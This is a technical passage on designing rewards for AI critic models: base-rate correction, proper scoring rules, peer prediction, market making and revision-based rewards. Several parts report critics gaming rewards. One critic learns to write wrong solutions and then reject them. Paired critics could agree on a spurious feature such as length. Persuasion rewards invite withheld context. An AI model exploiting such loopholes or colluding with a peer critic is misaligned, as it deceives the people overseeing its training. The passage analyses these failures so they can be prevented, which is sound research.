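The generator's ordinary outputs contain the flaws that the critic will meet in use, in their real proportions. But if most of the outputs are flawed, the reward again favours needless objections. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Better RL Training Data Utilization via Second-Order Rollout*, trained models to solve mathematics problems and to critique the solutions. Each correct verdict earned 0.7 points. Early in training, only about 10% of the solutions were right. A critic that recognised ten percentage points more of the wrong solutions and ten points fewer of the right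 ones would then gain an average of 0.056 points per solution. Late in training, when about 45% of solutions were right, the reward would still favour this shift towards rejection, but by only 0.007 points per solution.

One experiment with a 7-billion-parameter model compared three ways of handling an imbalance between right and wrong solutions in a critic's training data. With randomly chosen solutions, the critic's verdicts were right 74.9% of the time. Giving larger rewards for correct verdicts on the rarer kind of solution raised this to 77.4%, and keeping one right and one wrong solution to each problem raised it to 78.6%. Pairing solutions this way also prevents the critic from guessing the verdict from the problem's difficulty. But it discards every problem that the model always or never solves, so the critic gets no practice on the easiest and hardest ones.

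Letting the critic write its own training examples is riskier. In one variant, the model wrote the solutions but was rewarded only for its critiques. It apparently learned to write wrong solutions and then call them all wrong. Using solutions written in advance avoided this, and so did rewarding the model for correct solutions too.

Some training sets contain more sound examples than flawed ones. *TIM-PRM* (2025) trains a model to check reasoning about images, and most of its training labels are "correct". It gives extra weight to solutions that contain an error to keep the checker from approving everything.

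Researchers know where seeded flaws are because they inserted them, but a critic trained on such flaws, as CriticGPT was, can miss flaws that occur naturally. Jingxuan He and colleagues took about 150,000 working functions for each type of bug and added a random bug to a copy of each. A detector trained on these pairs of original and buggy functions was almost perfect on new seeded bugs. On real bugs where a program uses the wrong variable, its hit rate was 56 percentage points lower than on seeded ones. When the test also included a realistic amount of correct code, only 3% of its warnings were right.

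He et al. then tried other training sets for the same type of bug. The table shows results on a test set where about 0.5% of functions had a bug.

| Training examples | Precision | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| Seeded bugs, half of examples sound | 3.4% | 35.4% |
| Real bugs among many sound examples | 0% | 0% |
| Both sets mixed together | 5.7% | 24.1% |
| Balanced seeded bugs, then seeded bugs among many sound examples | 35.6% | 6.3% |
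| Balanced seeded bugs, then real bugs among many sound examples | 64.8% | 13.7% |

The detector trained only on real bugs never raised a warning, because it had only 626 of them to learn from among 118,888 sound functions. The two-stage detector first learned what to look for from seeded bugs, then learned what real bugs look like and how rare they are. He and colleagues also varied the number of sound examples in the second stage. As the share of sound functions rose from half to the realistic proportion, average precision, which summarises precision across all thresholds, rose from 7.4 to 21.0.

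These detectors were much smaller than today's models, but the experiment is still a reason for caution about the more recent result in favour of balance. Yang, Wang and colleagues tested their critics on sets in which half the outputs were flawed, which favours a critic trained on a balanced mix, while He and colleagues tested their detectors where bugs were rare. Together, the results suggest that balance helps a critic learn to tell flawed outputs from sound ones, but that a critic meant for rare flaws also needs to see many sound outputs.

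Training on pairs of flawed and corrected versions focuses the critic on the flaw, because length, topic and style stay nearly the same. Saunders and colleagues had labelers improve summaries step by step, then treated the last version as sound and every earlier one as flawed. If a labeler stopped too early, a flawed summary was labeled "sound". A critic could also learn to treat signs of human editing as evidence of soundness. Yang, Wang and colleagues avoided this editing problem by pairing two of the generator's own answers.

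Training on outputs verified to be sound is the most direct way to teach a critic when to endorse, but such outputs are expensive. In the FindTheFlaws collection by Recchia and colleagues, models introduced some of the flaws on instruction, and experts then reviewed and sometimes rewrote the results. If the sound examples in a training set mostly come from experts and the flawed ones from models, a critic can learn to recognise the author instead of the flaw. It is safer to take the sound examples from the same model that produced the flawed ones and have experts verify them.

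*Critique-Guided Distillation for Robust Reasoning via Refinement* (2025) varied the share of correct answers in a set of 25,000 training examples with critiques. Training on an even mix of correct and incorrect answers led to an average score of 39.9% on a group of benchmarks, compared with 38.6% when all the answers were correct and 36.8% when all were incorrect. This is only weak evidence about the best mix for a critic, because the differences are small and the benchmarks measured how well the models solved problems, not how well they judged answers.

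Whatever the mix of training examples, a label of "wrong" does not identify the error. In *Critique to Verify*, Yang, Guo and colleagues gave a small model a correct solution and had it write critiques, which is cheaper than using a stronger model. The trained critic will not have a correct solution when it is used, so critiques that only point out differences from one would teach it the wrong skill.

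### Correcting for a different base rate

A critic that gives probabilities learns the base rate of its training set along with everything else. If flaws are rarer in use, its probabilities will be too high. Let *b*<sub>t</sub> be the base rate in training and *b*<sub>u</sub> the base rate in use. A probability *p*<sub>t</sub> learned in training then corresponds to a probability *p*<sub>u</sub> in use, where

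$$\frac{p_u}{1-p_u} = \frac{p_t}{1-p_t} \times \frac{b_u/(1-b_u)}{b_t/(1-b_t)}$$

Suppose a critic trained on a half-flawed set gives an output a 90% chance of being flawed, which is odds of 9 to 1. In use, 2% of outputs are flawed, or odds of 1 to 49. The corrected odds are 9 to 49, a probability of about 16%.

Counting cases gives the same answer. Suppose 9% of flawed outputs and 1% of sound ones receive this verdict. Among 10,000 outputs, 200 are flawed and 18 of those receive it, along with 98 of the 9,800 sound ones. So 18 of the 116 outputs with this verdict are flawed. The critic would have to give a probability of 98% for the actual chance of a flaw to be even.

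Giving extra weight to one kind of example calls for the same correction. In *Taking the PULSE of Medical Reasoning*, errors make up 26% of the training steps but have three times the weight, so the classifier learns as if they made up about 51%. If it is otherwise well calibrated, a score of 50% means about a 25% chance of error on steps like those in the training set.

The correction works only if both the flawed and the sound outputs in training resemble those in use. Seeded bugs often don't resemble the flaws that occur in use. Correcting for the base rate also leaves the order of the critic's scores unchanged, so it cannot help a critic that ranks sound outputs above flawed ones. The gains in average precision that He and colleagues found came from a better ranking, so correcting the old detector's probabilities could not have produced them. For the same reason, the correction cannot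 turn a critic of minor issues into a critic of serious ones.

A single overall correction can also go wrong when training balances right and wrong answers to each question separately. The critic then never learns that some questions are harder than others, so the correction is too large for hard questions and too small for easy ones. With the flaw rates from the news study, a 90% verdict should become about 89% for the trade war question and 47% for the World Cup question.

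Finally, the critic's probabilities have to be accurate to begin with. If outputs with a 90% verdict were flawed only 75% of the time in tests on the training mix, the correct figure at a base rate of 2% would be about 6%, not 16%. A developer who has labelled outputs from actual use can fit a more flexible correction. Epping and colleagues asked some of their labelers for probabilities and adjusted them with

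$$\ln\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \alpha \ln\frac{p}{1-p} + \beta$$

where *p* is the original probability and *p*′ the adjusted one. They chose α and β to fit images with known answers. The base-rate correction is the special case where α is 1 and β is the logarithm of the ratio of base-rate odds. With 20% of the feedback images cancerous, averaging nine people's yes/no answers missed 28% of the cancerous cells. Adjusting each person's probabilities and then the group's average cut this to about 9%, with a false-alarm rate of about 3%.

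That experiment had 116 different images of cancerous cells to fit the adjustment. When flaws are rare, a developer will usually have fewer known cases. A random sample of 500 outputs at a base rate of 2% contains about ten flaws, which is consistent with a true base rate from about 1% to 3.6%. After adjustment, the 90% verdict could then correspond to a probability of a flaw anywhere from 8% to 25%.

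## Scoring objections and endorsements by one rule

Balancing the training set, as Yang, Guo and colleagues did, stops a critic from gaining reward by rejecting everything, but only while half the outputs are flawed. A developer can also design the reward so that a critic that always gives the same verdict averages zero reward at any base rate. Weather forecasters have long had a similar requirement. As Hogan, Ferro and colleagues (2010) explain, Gandin and Murphy called a measure of yes-or-no forecasts "equitable" if all systems that forecast at random, or always issue the same forecast, get the same expected score, typically zero.

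Rewarding plain accuracy does not meet this requirement. *DeepCritic* (2025), which trains models to critique step-by-step solutions, gives 1 point for a correct final judgment and 0 otherwise. If 70% of outputs are flawed, a critic that objects to everything averages 0.70 points per output under such a reward. The critic from the opening example, with a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 10%, averages 0.83.

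### A rule that pays nothing for a constant verdict

Suppose a right objection earns *x* points and a wrong one loses *y*. A critic that always objects is right on a share *b* of the outputs, where *b* is the base rate, so it averages

$$b\,x - (1-b)\,y$$

This is zero when *x*/*y* = (1−*b*)/*b*, and the simplest choice is *x* = 1−*b* and *y* = *b*. Applying the same reasoning to a critic that always endorses gives a gain of *b* points for a right endorsement and a loss of 1−*b* points for a wrong one.

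| | Output is flawed | Output is sound |
|---|---|---|
| Critic objects | 1−*b* (+0.30 at a 70% base rate) | −*b* (−0.70) |
| Critic endorses | −(1−*b*) (−0.30) | *b* (+0.70) |

To find the average score of a critic with hit rate *h* and false-alarm rate *f*, add up what it earns on flawed outputs and on sound ones:

$$b(1-b)\,[h-(1-h)] + b(1-b)\,[(1-f)-f] = 2b(1-b)(h-f)$$

For the example critic, this is 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.7, or about 0.29. A critic that gives every output the same verdict earns nothing, because its hit and false-alarm rates are equal (both 100% or both 0%). A critic that objects at random also earns nothing.

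Objections and endorsements each contribute half of the total, 0.147 for the example critic. Rewarding only objections, with zero for silence, would therefore rank critics in the same order. This objection-only reward is the simple reward from earlier with its penalty set to *b*/(1−*b*), or 2.33 at a 70% base rate. Rewarding endorsements matters more when the critic can also decline to give a verdict, because the reward then encourages it to say that an output is sound.

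The difference *h*−*f* is Youden's index, which comes from medical testing. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, recommend it for choosing models that measure how often other models misbehave. If two generators differ by 10 percentage points in how often they produce flawed outputs, the example critic will on average measure a difference of 7 points, because it multiplies every such difference by *h*−*f*. For reporting, Collot, Fraser and colleagues prefer balanced accuracy, which is the average of the hit rate and the share of sound outputs that the critic endorses. It equals half of one plus Youden's index, so the example critic gets 0.85 and a critic that always gives the same verdict gets 0.5.

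Youden's index doesn't depend on the base rate, but the score above does, through the factor 2*b*(1−*b*). At a base rate of 0.1%, the example critic averages only 0.0014 points per output. Dividing every reward by that factor restores an average of 0.7, but the critic then gains 500 points for catching a flaw and loses 500 for missing one, while it gains or loses only about half a point for a verdict on a sound output. Most rewards are therefore small, with an occasional very large gain or loss.

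### Scoring stated probabilities

A yes-or-no verdict hides how sure the critic is. A developer can ask for a probability instead, but a careless way of scoring it will encourage exaggeration. *ProCrit* (2026) trains a critic for a model that detects sarcasm in pairs of images and text. The critic gives each proposed answer a score *s*, and one part of its reward is *s*−1 if the answer is right and 1−*s* if it is wrong. If the answer has a probability *p* of being wrong, this part averages

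$$(1-s)(2p-1)$$

A critic does best by giving the lowest possible score when *p* is above one half and the highest when *p* is below one half. It should therefore give an answer it thinks is 60% likely to be wrong the same score as one it is certain is wrong. If scores run from 0 to 1 and 70% of the answers are wrong, an uninformed critic can earn an average of 0.4 points per answer by giving every answer a zero.

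A scoring rule is "proper" if a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating its real probability, and "strictly proper" if every other statement does worse, as Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, define the terms. The best-known example is the Brier score, which dates from a 1950 paper on weather forecasts. It is the squared difference between the stated probability *q* and the outcome, which counts as 1 for a flawed output and 0 for a sound one. Lower scores are better. If the critic believes that the probability of a flaw is *p*, it expects a score of

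$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = (q-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

The second term on the right does not depend on what the critic states, and the first is zero only when *q* equals *p*, so exaggerating in either direction makes the expected score worse.

The logarithmic score is also strictly proper. It is the logarithm of the probability that the critic gave to what turned out to be true. To make an uninformed critic earn nothing, subtract the score it would get by simply stating the base rate:

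$$\text{score} = \begin{cases} \ln\dfrac{q}{b} & \text{if the output is flawed} \\[2ex] \ln\dfrac{1-q}{1-b} & \text{if it is sound} \end{cases}$$

The subtracted part does not depend on *q*, so the rule stays proper. The same subtraction works for the Brier score. The table shows the example critic's scores under all three rules at a 70% base rate. For the two probability rules, the critic states the true probability of a flaw, which is 95% when it objects and 34% when it endorses.

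| | Share of outputs | Verdict rule | Logarithmic gain | Brier gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right objection | 56% | +0.30 | +0.30 | +0.09 |
| Wrong objection | 3% | −0.70 | −1.77 | −0.41 |
| Right endorsement | 27% | +0.70 | +0.79 | +0.37 |
| Wrong endorsement | 14% | −0.30 | −0.72 | −0.34 |
| Average | | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.09 |

Under each rule, a correct endorsement scores more than twice as high as a correct objection, because an endorsement is more informative when flaws are this common. At a base rate of 0.1% the order reverses, and under the logarithmic rule a correct objection scores 2.07 while a correct endorsement scores less than 0.001. The base rate determines which verdict scores higher, so nobody has to decide in advance which one to encourage.

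An uninformed critic that always states a probability other than the base rate scores below zero on average. At a 70% base rate, for example, always stating 95% loses 0.32 points per output under the logarithmic rule. Ideally, perhaps, all uninformed critics would get the same score, but Jolliffe and Stephenson (2008) prove in *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasts Can Never Be Equitable* that this is impossible for any strictly proper rule that averages separate scores for each forecast. A strictly proper rule must make 70% the best probability to state when the chance of a flaw is 70%. An uninformed critic at a 70% base rate is in that situation, so stating 70% must score better than any other constant. Jolliffe and Stephenson consider propriety more fundamental than giving all uninformed forecasts the same score. The unequal scores do no harm in training a critic, because an uninformed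 critic still can't average above zero.

The choice between the two probability rules depends mostly on how to treat confident mistakes. The logarithmic rule sets no limit on losses. At a 70% base rate, a critic that gives a flawed output a 0.1% chance of being flawed loses 6.6 points, and one that gives it 0% loses infinitely many. To limit losses, a developer can restrict the stated probabilities to between, say, 1% and 99%, or use the Brier score, under which a critic can never lose more than one point.

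Forecasters often also divide by the baseline's score, which gives a "skill score" on which a perfect forecast gets 1. *Interpreting the skill score form of forecast performance metrics* criticises this practice, partly because it biases both the Brier and logarithmic versions. Jolliffe and Stephenson add that the Brier skill score stops being proper if its base rate comes from the outcomes it scores, except in very large samples. Subtraction alone avoids this problem because the subtracted amount doesn't depend on the forecast.

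### Keeping scores apart from decisions

If an output is flawed with probability *p* and the base rate of flaws is *b*, the verdict rule gives an average score of *p*−*b* for an objection and *b*−*p* for an endorsement. The critic therefore scores best by objecting whenever an output is more likely than average to be flawed. At a 70% base rate, it should endorse an output with a 65% chance of a flaw, and at a 0.1% base rate, it should object to one with a 0.2% chance, though neither verdict is a sensible guide to what to do with the output.

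The probability version avoids this, because the developer can train the critic first and choose the threshold for action afterwards. If a needless objection costs *C*<sub>f</sub> and a missed flaw costs *C*<sub>m</sub>, objecting is worthwhile when

$$p > \frac{C_f}{C_f + C_m}$$

If a missed flaw is 19 times as harmful as a false alarm, the threshold is 5%. At the 70% base rate, outputs the example critic endorses have a 34% chance of being flawed, so none of them should be released without another check. If the relative harms change later, only the threshold needs to change.

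The verdict rule implicitly treats one missed flaw as equal to (1−*b*)/*b* false alarms, which is easy to overlook. Collot and colleagues compare two judges on 1,000 examples, 83 of which contained a violation. The first judge caught 63 violations and raised 133 false alarms, and the second caught 47 and raised 69. Youden's index is higher for the first, at 0.61 against 0.49. The first judge catches 16 more violations but raises 64 more false alarms, or four for each extra violation. At this base rate, the rule would still favour it with up to eleven. The first judge is better for comparing how often different generators produce violations, which is Collot and colleagues' purpose, but the second is better for someone who would accept only two false alarms to catch one more violation.

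### When the base rate varies

Both rules need a base rate, and any error in it lets an uninformed critic earn reward. If the reward assumes a rate *b*′ and the true rate is *b*, always objecting earns *b*−*b*′ per output under the verdict rule, and always endorsing earns *b*′−*b*. Suppose a generator improves during training until only half its outputs are flawed, but the reward still assumes 70%. A critic can then earn 0.2 points per output by endorsing everything.

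Differences between tasks open a similar loophole. In the broadcasters' study of news answers, 48% of answers about a trade war had a significant issue, compared with 9% of answers about the World Cup. With equal numbers of both, the overall rate is 28.5%. If that is the base rate for every answer, a critic could earn 0.195 points per output just by recognising the question, rejecting every trade war answer and endorsing every World Cup answer. That is about two thirds of what the example critic would earn. Giving each question its own base rate reduces this critic's score to zero.

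Many training methods already sample several responses to each prompt, so the share of flawed ones in the group can serve as the base rate. If every response is flawed, the critic gets no reward for a correct objection and no penalty for a wrong endorsement, so it learns nothing from that prompt. This also removes the reward for writing wrong solutions and rejecting them all, a trick that Yang, Wang and colleagues encountered.

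### Soundness is harder to demonstrate

An objection can come with proof, which is why Deng and colleagues could pay so little for a rejection without a failing input. An endorsement cannot, and one might think that it deserves less credit for this reason. But a scoring rule needs only to know whether the verdict was right, and in training an answer key can often settle that for both kinds. (A right verdict can still rest on an invented flaw, which calls for a separate check.)

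Without an answer key, "sound" can only mean that some checker looked and found nothing. This penalises a critic that is better than the checker. If the checker finds 80% of flaws and never flags a sound output, then at a true base rate of 70% it will label 56% of outputs as flawed. A perfect critic would appear to raise false alarms on 32% of the outputs labelled sound and would score 0.34 under the verdict rule, while a critic that missed the same flaws as the checker would score 0.49. Some of the scoring should therefore use seeded flaws and expert-verified answers.

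### The bias from checking only flagged outputs

Once a critic is in use, people tend to check only the outputs it flags and release the rest unread, so nobody records its wrong endorsements. A developer who counts every endorsement as right will reward the critic for not objecting. At a 70% base rate, endorsing everything would appear to earn 0.70 points per output, compared with 0.43 for the example critic.

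Ignoring endorsements is safer, since the scores for objections are enough to rank critics. But those scores depend on the base rate, which the developer can't estimate from flagged outputs alone. Of the outputs that the example critic flags, 95% are flawed. If the developer used 95% as the base rate, the critic's objections would score zero on average. The same would happen to any critic, however good, if the developer used the flaw rate among that critic's flagged outputs as the base rate. OpenAI's test on "flawless" answers had a related problem. Contractors reviewed only the answers that OpenAI's critic flagged, so its hit rate remained unknown.

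The remedy is to audit a random sample of endorsed outputs. In the example with 1,000 outputs, the critic endorses 410, of which 140 are flawed. An audit of 41 would find about 14 flaws, and multiplying by ten gives an estimate of 140. Adding the 560 flaws the critic caught gives a hit rate of 80%, although with such a small audit the estimate could easily fall between about 74% and 87%. The auditors should preferably not know the critic's verdict.

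The same method works for rewards. If each endorsed output has a 10% chance of being audited, the developer can give no reward for unaudited endorsements and multiply the rewards for audited ones by ten, so that an audited endorsement earns 7 points if it is right and loses 3 if it is wrong. The average reward stays the same, but the rewards become noisier. The critic must also be unable to predict which outputs will be audited.

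Auditing is much less efficient when flaws are rare. In the second example, the critic endorses 89,930 of 100,000 outputs, and 20 of those it endorses are flawed. Checking 1% of the endorsed outputs means reading about 900 of them, with only about a one in five chance of finding any flaw. If the critic gives probabilities, the developer can audit the more suspicious outputs more often and divide each result by that output's chance of selection. This focuses the audit on outputs more likely to be flawed while keeping the estimate unbiased.

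### Scoring critics against each other

Peer prediction methods are designed for outputs whose truth is impractical to establish. They score a person or model by comparing its report with the reports of others. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser introduced the idea in 2005. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026) describes their method as rewarding each report by how well it predicts the report of a randomly chosen peer. If everyone starts from the same expectations, honest reporting is an equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by deviating alone. But in some other equilibria nobody reports anything informative, and these can reward participants just as well.

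The simplest scheme gives one point whenever two critics agree, which can reward objecting to everything more than honest reporting. At a 70% base rate, two critics with the example critic's rates and independent errors agree 72% of the time if both report honestly, and all of the time if both object to everything.

In 2013 Dasgupta and Ghosh found a way around this by using many similar tasks. Kong (2021), in *More Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Finite Number of Tasks*, explains that such methods no longer require the designer to know the participants' starting expectations, or the participants to report anything beyond their answers. For two possible verdicts, the idea is to pay for agreement on the same output and subtract agreement between verdicts on different outputs. Critics that always object agree just as often in both cases, so they earn nothing. The two honest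 critics agree 72.2% of the time on the same output and 51.6% of the time on different ones, and earn 0.206. In general, if the second critic has rates *h*′ and *f*′ and the errors are independent, the first critic's average is

$$2b(1-b)(h-f)(h'-f')$$

This score is the verdict rule's score multiplied by the other critic's Youden index, so a perfect peer gives the same score as an answer key, and a weaker peer gives a scaled-down version. The developer does not need to know the base rate.

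*Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues, 2016) extends the approach to more than two possible reports, which would allow grades of severity. Its Correlated Agreement mechanism rewards pairs of reports that occur together more often than they would by chance. The paper proves that no equilibrium yields a higher reward than honest reporting, and that honest reporting yields a strictly higher reward than any strategy of reporting without looking.

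These guarantees have gaps that matter for AI critics. If both critics call every flawed output sound and every sound one flawed, both differences in the formula become negative, and their product is the same as if the critics had labelled every output correctly. The proofs in *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* (2025) make the same exception for a consistent relabelling of the answers. Checking the critics on a few outputs of known quality is enough to rule out such a reversal.

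Shared errors are a more serious problem. Suppose two critics both object to the longer half of the outputs, and length has nothing to do with flaws. They always agree on the same output and agree half the time on different ones, so they earn 0.5, more than twice what honest reviewing earned. The proofs don't cover this case because they concern what critics do with one piece of information about each task, and here both critics have switched to another. Two copies of the same model could easily find such a shortcut. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), cited in Kong's *Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Constant Number of Tasks* (2019), make a similar argument in a paper subtitled "Peer-Prediction Makes Things Worse". Where a trusted evaluator can check a few items, they prefer to reward only agreement with those checks. For critics, that favours spending a limited budget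 on random audits before using peer scores.

There is some experimental evidence from language models, though it concerns answers to questions and not critiques. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, score an answer by how much it helps a separate "expert" model predict another model's answer:

$$\ln P(\text{other answer} \mid \text{this answer}) - \ln P(\text{other answer})$$

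This has the same form as the logarithmic rule, with a peer's answer in place of the truth. In one experiment, Qiu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. Then training it on 120,000 pairs of answers with high and low peer scores recovered most of the lost accuracy, although the expert had only 135 million parameters. Using a 7-billion-parameter model as an ordinary judge worked less well. In separate tests, ordinary judges did worse than random guessing at telling honest models from deceptive ones when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times their size. Peer prediction still worked when the size gap was more than a hundredfold.

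Only one of the four models that supplied answers in the training experiment was instructed to deceive, so the honest majority gave the expert something true to predict. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that their theorems do not cover collusion. Training can also easily break another assumption. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (2025) points out that the usual guarantees concern the average score and hold only for participants who value each extra point equally. Qiu and colleagues trained on the highest- and lowest-scoring answers, which uses the scores' order but not their size, so the guarantees do not carry over automatically.

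### Paying for a change in a judge's belief

The rules so far score what the critic reports. A developer may also want to reward the critic for leaving the judge who reads its critique better informed. The logarithmic rule is easy to adapt for this if the truth is known. Let *j*<sub>0</sub> be the judge's probability of a flaw before reading the critique and *j*<sub>1</sub> the probability afterwards. The critic earns ln(*j*<sub>1</sub>/*j*<sub>0</sub>) if the output is flawed and ln((1−*j*<sub>1</sub>)/(1−*j*<sub>0</sub>)) if it is sound. A critique that moves the judge from 70% to 90% therefore earns 0.25 if the output is flawed and loses 1.10 if it is sound.

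A critic can't increase this reward by spreading its arguments over several comments, because the rewards for successive changes in the judge's belief add up to the reward for the whole change. But the judge has to know the base rate first. If it starts at a 50% chance of a flaw when 70% of outputs are flawed, a critic can get a reward of 0.08 per output without reading anything, just by persuading the judge to believe 70% every time.

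Such a reward can be hard to learn from. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a critic on fixed solutions to mathematics problems, using the correct answers to compute two different rewards. The critic learned to classify solutions accurately when rewarded for correct classifications, but it improved only slowly when rewarded for convincing a weaker model of the true verdict. They suspect that the weaker model was too hard to persuade or its decisions too noisy. The critic could evidently tell right solutions from wrong ones, so a developer who only needs verdicts would do better to score them directly.

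*AI safety via market making* (Hubinger, 2020) proposes a version for questions whose answers nobody knows. One model predicts what a person will think about a question at the end of the process. A second model, the adversary, then writes something meant to move the person's opinion as far as possible from that prediction. The first model updates its prediction, and the two repeat this until the predictions stop changing. In the market analogy, the first model sets a price and the adversary profits by moving it. The developer keeps the first model and discards the adversary. Ideally, the final prediction is what the person would believe after hearing every relevant argument.

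Here the adversary's reward depends on movement alone, so it could earn more by releasing its information in small pieces. Hubinger therefore requires both models to be "myopic", optimizing only for the current step. *From Competition to Coordination* (2025), which applies market making to groups of language models, suggests hiding past information from agents for a similar reason. It is uncertain whether training can reliably produce myopia, and Hubinger proposes extra oversight to enforce it.

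A settled belief may also be wrong, as one commenter on the proposal pointed out. In another example from the discussion, a person can inspect a large number of coin flips only one at a time. If the exchange is much shorter than the list of coins, the adversary can keep shifting the person's estimate slightly by revealing one coin after another, and the person never learns the total. A judge hearing from a critic of a very long piece of code would be in much the same position.

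Rewarding immediate changes in belief can discourage a critic from giving context. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2026), in *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets*, give a numerical example that fits code review. Suppose the reader starts with a 10% probability that a program is faulty. A suspicious line raises this to 40%, but a fact about how the program uses that line lowers it to 20%. A critic that earns more for a larger change will mention the line and leave out the fact about its use.

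They solve this by calculating every reward at the end, using everything that anyone has contributed. If another critic supplies the missing fact, the final probability is 20%. Measured against that 20%, moving the reader from 10% to 40% was harmful and earns −0.05 on the logarithmic scale, while mentioning both facts at once would have earned +0.04. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh prove that, under this rule, the first contributor does best to say something that later contributors cannot profitably overturn.

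That is still not the same as saying what is most useful. In their remaining problem case, a true claim has a misleading rebuttal that is easy to make but takes a lot of work to answer. For example, a critic might find a real bug that takes days of testing to prove, while anyone can write a plausible paragraph about why it doesn't matter. Since the critic would probably lose that exchange, it does better not to report the bug.

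## Rewarding a critique by the revision that follows

A developer can score a critique by the revision it leads to, rather than by whether it convinces a judge. The generator answers a question, the critic writes a critique, and the generator revises its answer after reading it. The critic earns a reward if the revision is right. The developer needs an answer key or tests to check the revision, but nobody has to judge the critique itself.

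Rewarding a critique by the revision that follows is attractive because a critic can give the right verdict and still be no help. In *RefCritic*, Tang, Xiang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a critic on about 10,000 critiques written by a larger model and tested it on AIME 2025 problems. Fine-tuning raised the accuracy of its verdicts from 51.8% to 80.6%, but the generator's accuracy rose only from 14.4% to 15.0% when it revised its answers using these critiques. The critic often reached the right verdict by faulty reasoning, or located an error without giving useful guidance on how to correct it.

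### Repairs and damage

A revision can repair a wrong answer, but it can also break a right one. Let the repair rate *R* be the share of wrong answers that become right, and the damage rate *D* the share of right answers that become wrong. With a base rate *b* of wrong answers, accuracy changes by

$$b\,R - (1-b)\,D$$

Suppose critiques lead to the repair of 30% of wrong answers and the loss of 10% of right ones. If 60% of the answers are wrong, accuracy rises by 14 percentage points. If only 5% are wrong, it falls by 8 points. The two effects cancel when the generator's initial accuracy is

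$$\frac{R}{R+D}$$

which is 75% in this example. Above that level, critiquing every answer does more harm than good.

Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, had 29 open models reconsider their own answers and measured separately how often they repaired wrong answers and broke right ones. Llama-3.1-8B, working on grade-school mathematics, started at 17% accuracy, repaired 35.0% of its wrong answers and broke 19.1% of its right ones. Llama-3.1-70B, answering yes/no questions about short texts, started at 89%, also repaired 35.0% and broke only 5.4%. The smaller model's accuracy rose by 25.5 points. The larger model's revisions were clearly better, but its accuracy fell by 1.1 points because it had few wrong answers to repair and many right ones to break.

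Reitich (2026) points out in *Correction and Corruption* that, for revision not to lower accuracy, the repair rate must be at least three times the damage rate when initial accuracy is 75%, and 19 times when it is 95%. At 95%, a damage rate above 5.3% therefore lowers accuracy even if revision repairs every wrong answer. The repair rate may also fall as generators improve. According to *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026), 62% of GPT-3.5's errors were calculation slips, which a second look can often fix, compared with 22% for a stronger DeepSeek model. After three rounds of reconsidering, GPT-3.5 had corrected 68% of its errors and DeepSeek 20%.

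An accurate critic can limit the damage if the generator revises only after an objection. The repair rate is then the critic's hit rate times the chance that revising a wrong answer fixes it, and the damage rate is the critic's false-alarm rate times the chance that revising a right answer breaks it. The example critic from earlier has a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 10%. Suppose revision repairs 40% of the wrong answers this critic flags and breaks half of the right answers it flags. The repair rate is then 32% and the damage rate is 5%, so critiques are worthwhile until the generator's initial accuracy reaches about 86%.

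An older result for GPT-4 illustrates how much it matters to judge which answers need revising. Huang and colleagues reported in 2024 that GPT-4 solved 191 of 200 grade-school problems, but only 183 after reviewing its own answers. Reitich notes that only nine answers were wrong to begin with, so the review must have changed between 8 and 17 right answers to wrong ones. When the experimenters used the answer key to stop GPT-4 from revising right answers, it corrected four of its nine errors, raising the score to 195.

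### Three rewards that failed in different ways

*Critique-RL* tests several ways of turning revisions into a reward. The experimenters trained a 3-billion-parameter generator to follow critiques faithfully, then froze it and trained only the critic, using problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. Let *c*<sub>0</sub> be 1 if the first answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let *c*<sub>1</sub> be the same for the revision. The three rewards were

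$$\text{plain} = c_1$$

$$\text{improvement} = c_1 - c_0$$

$$\text{repair} = \begin{cases} 1.0 & \text{if } c_0 = 0 \text{ and } c_1 = 1 \\ 0.2 & \text{if } c_0 = 1 \text{ and } c_1 = 1 \\ 0 & \text{if } c_1 = 0 \end{cases}$$

The plain and improvement rewards made the critic too conservative. The generator broke fewer right answers but didn't repair many more wrong ones. The repair reward made the critic too aggressive, so the generator repaired more wrong answers but still broke many right ones. Each reward improved the critic's verdicts on one kind of answer, right or wrong, and worsened them on the other.

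The plain and improvement rewards unsurprisingly had the same effect, because they differ only by *c*<sub>0</sub>, and the first answer is already fixed when the critic starts writing. If that answer is wrong, both rewards give 1 for a right revision and 0 for a wrong one. If it is right, the plain reward gives 1 or 0 and the improvement reward gives 0 or −1. Either way, a critique that leads to a right revision scores one point more than one that leads to a wrong revision. Subtracting *c*<sub>0</sub> can make training less noisy, but it can't change which critique is best.

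The repair reward does change the critic's incentives. Suppose the generator keeps its answer after an endorsement and revises it after an objection, and let *p* be the chance that the answer is wrong. Under the plain reward, an endorsement earns 1−*p* on average and an objection earns *pR* + (1−*p*)(1−*D*). Objecting earns more when

$$p > \frac{D}{R+D}$$

This is also the point at which a revision starts to raise expected accuracy, so the plain reward asks for the right behaviour. If *R* and *D* are equal, the critic should object when the chance of an error is above 50%. Under the repair reward, breaking a right answer costs only 0.2 points while repairing a wrong one gains a full point, and the condition becomes

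$$p > \frac{0.2D}{R+0.2D}$$

With equal rates, the critic now gets more reward on average by objecting whenever the chance of an error is above 17%. It therefore objects to an answer with a 30% chance of being wrong, even though the revision lowers accuracy on average.

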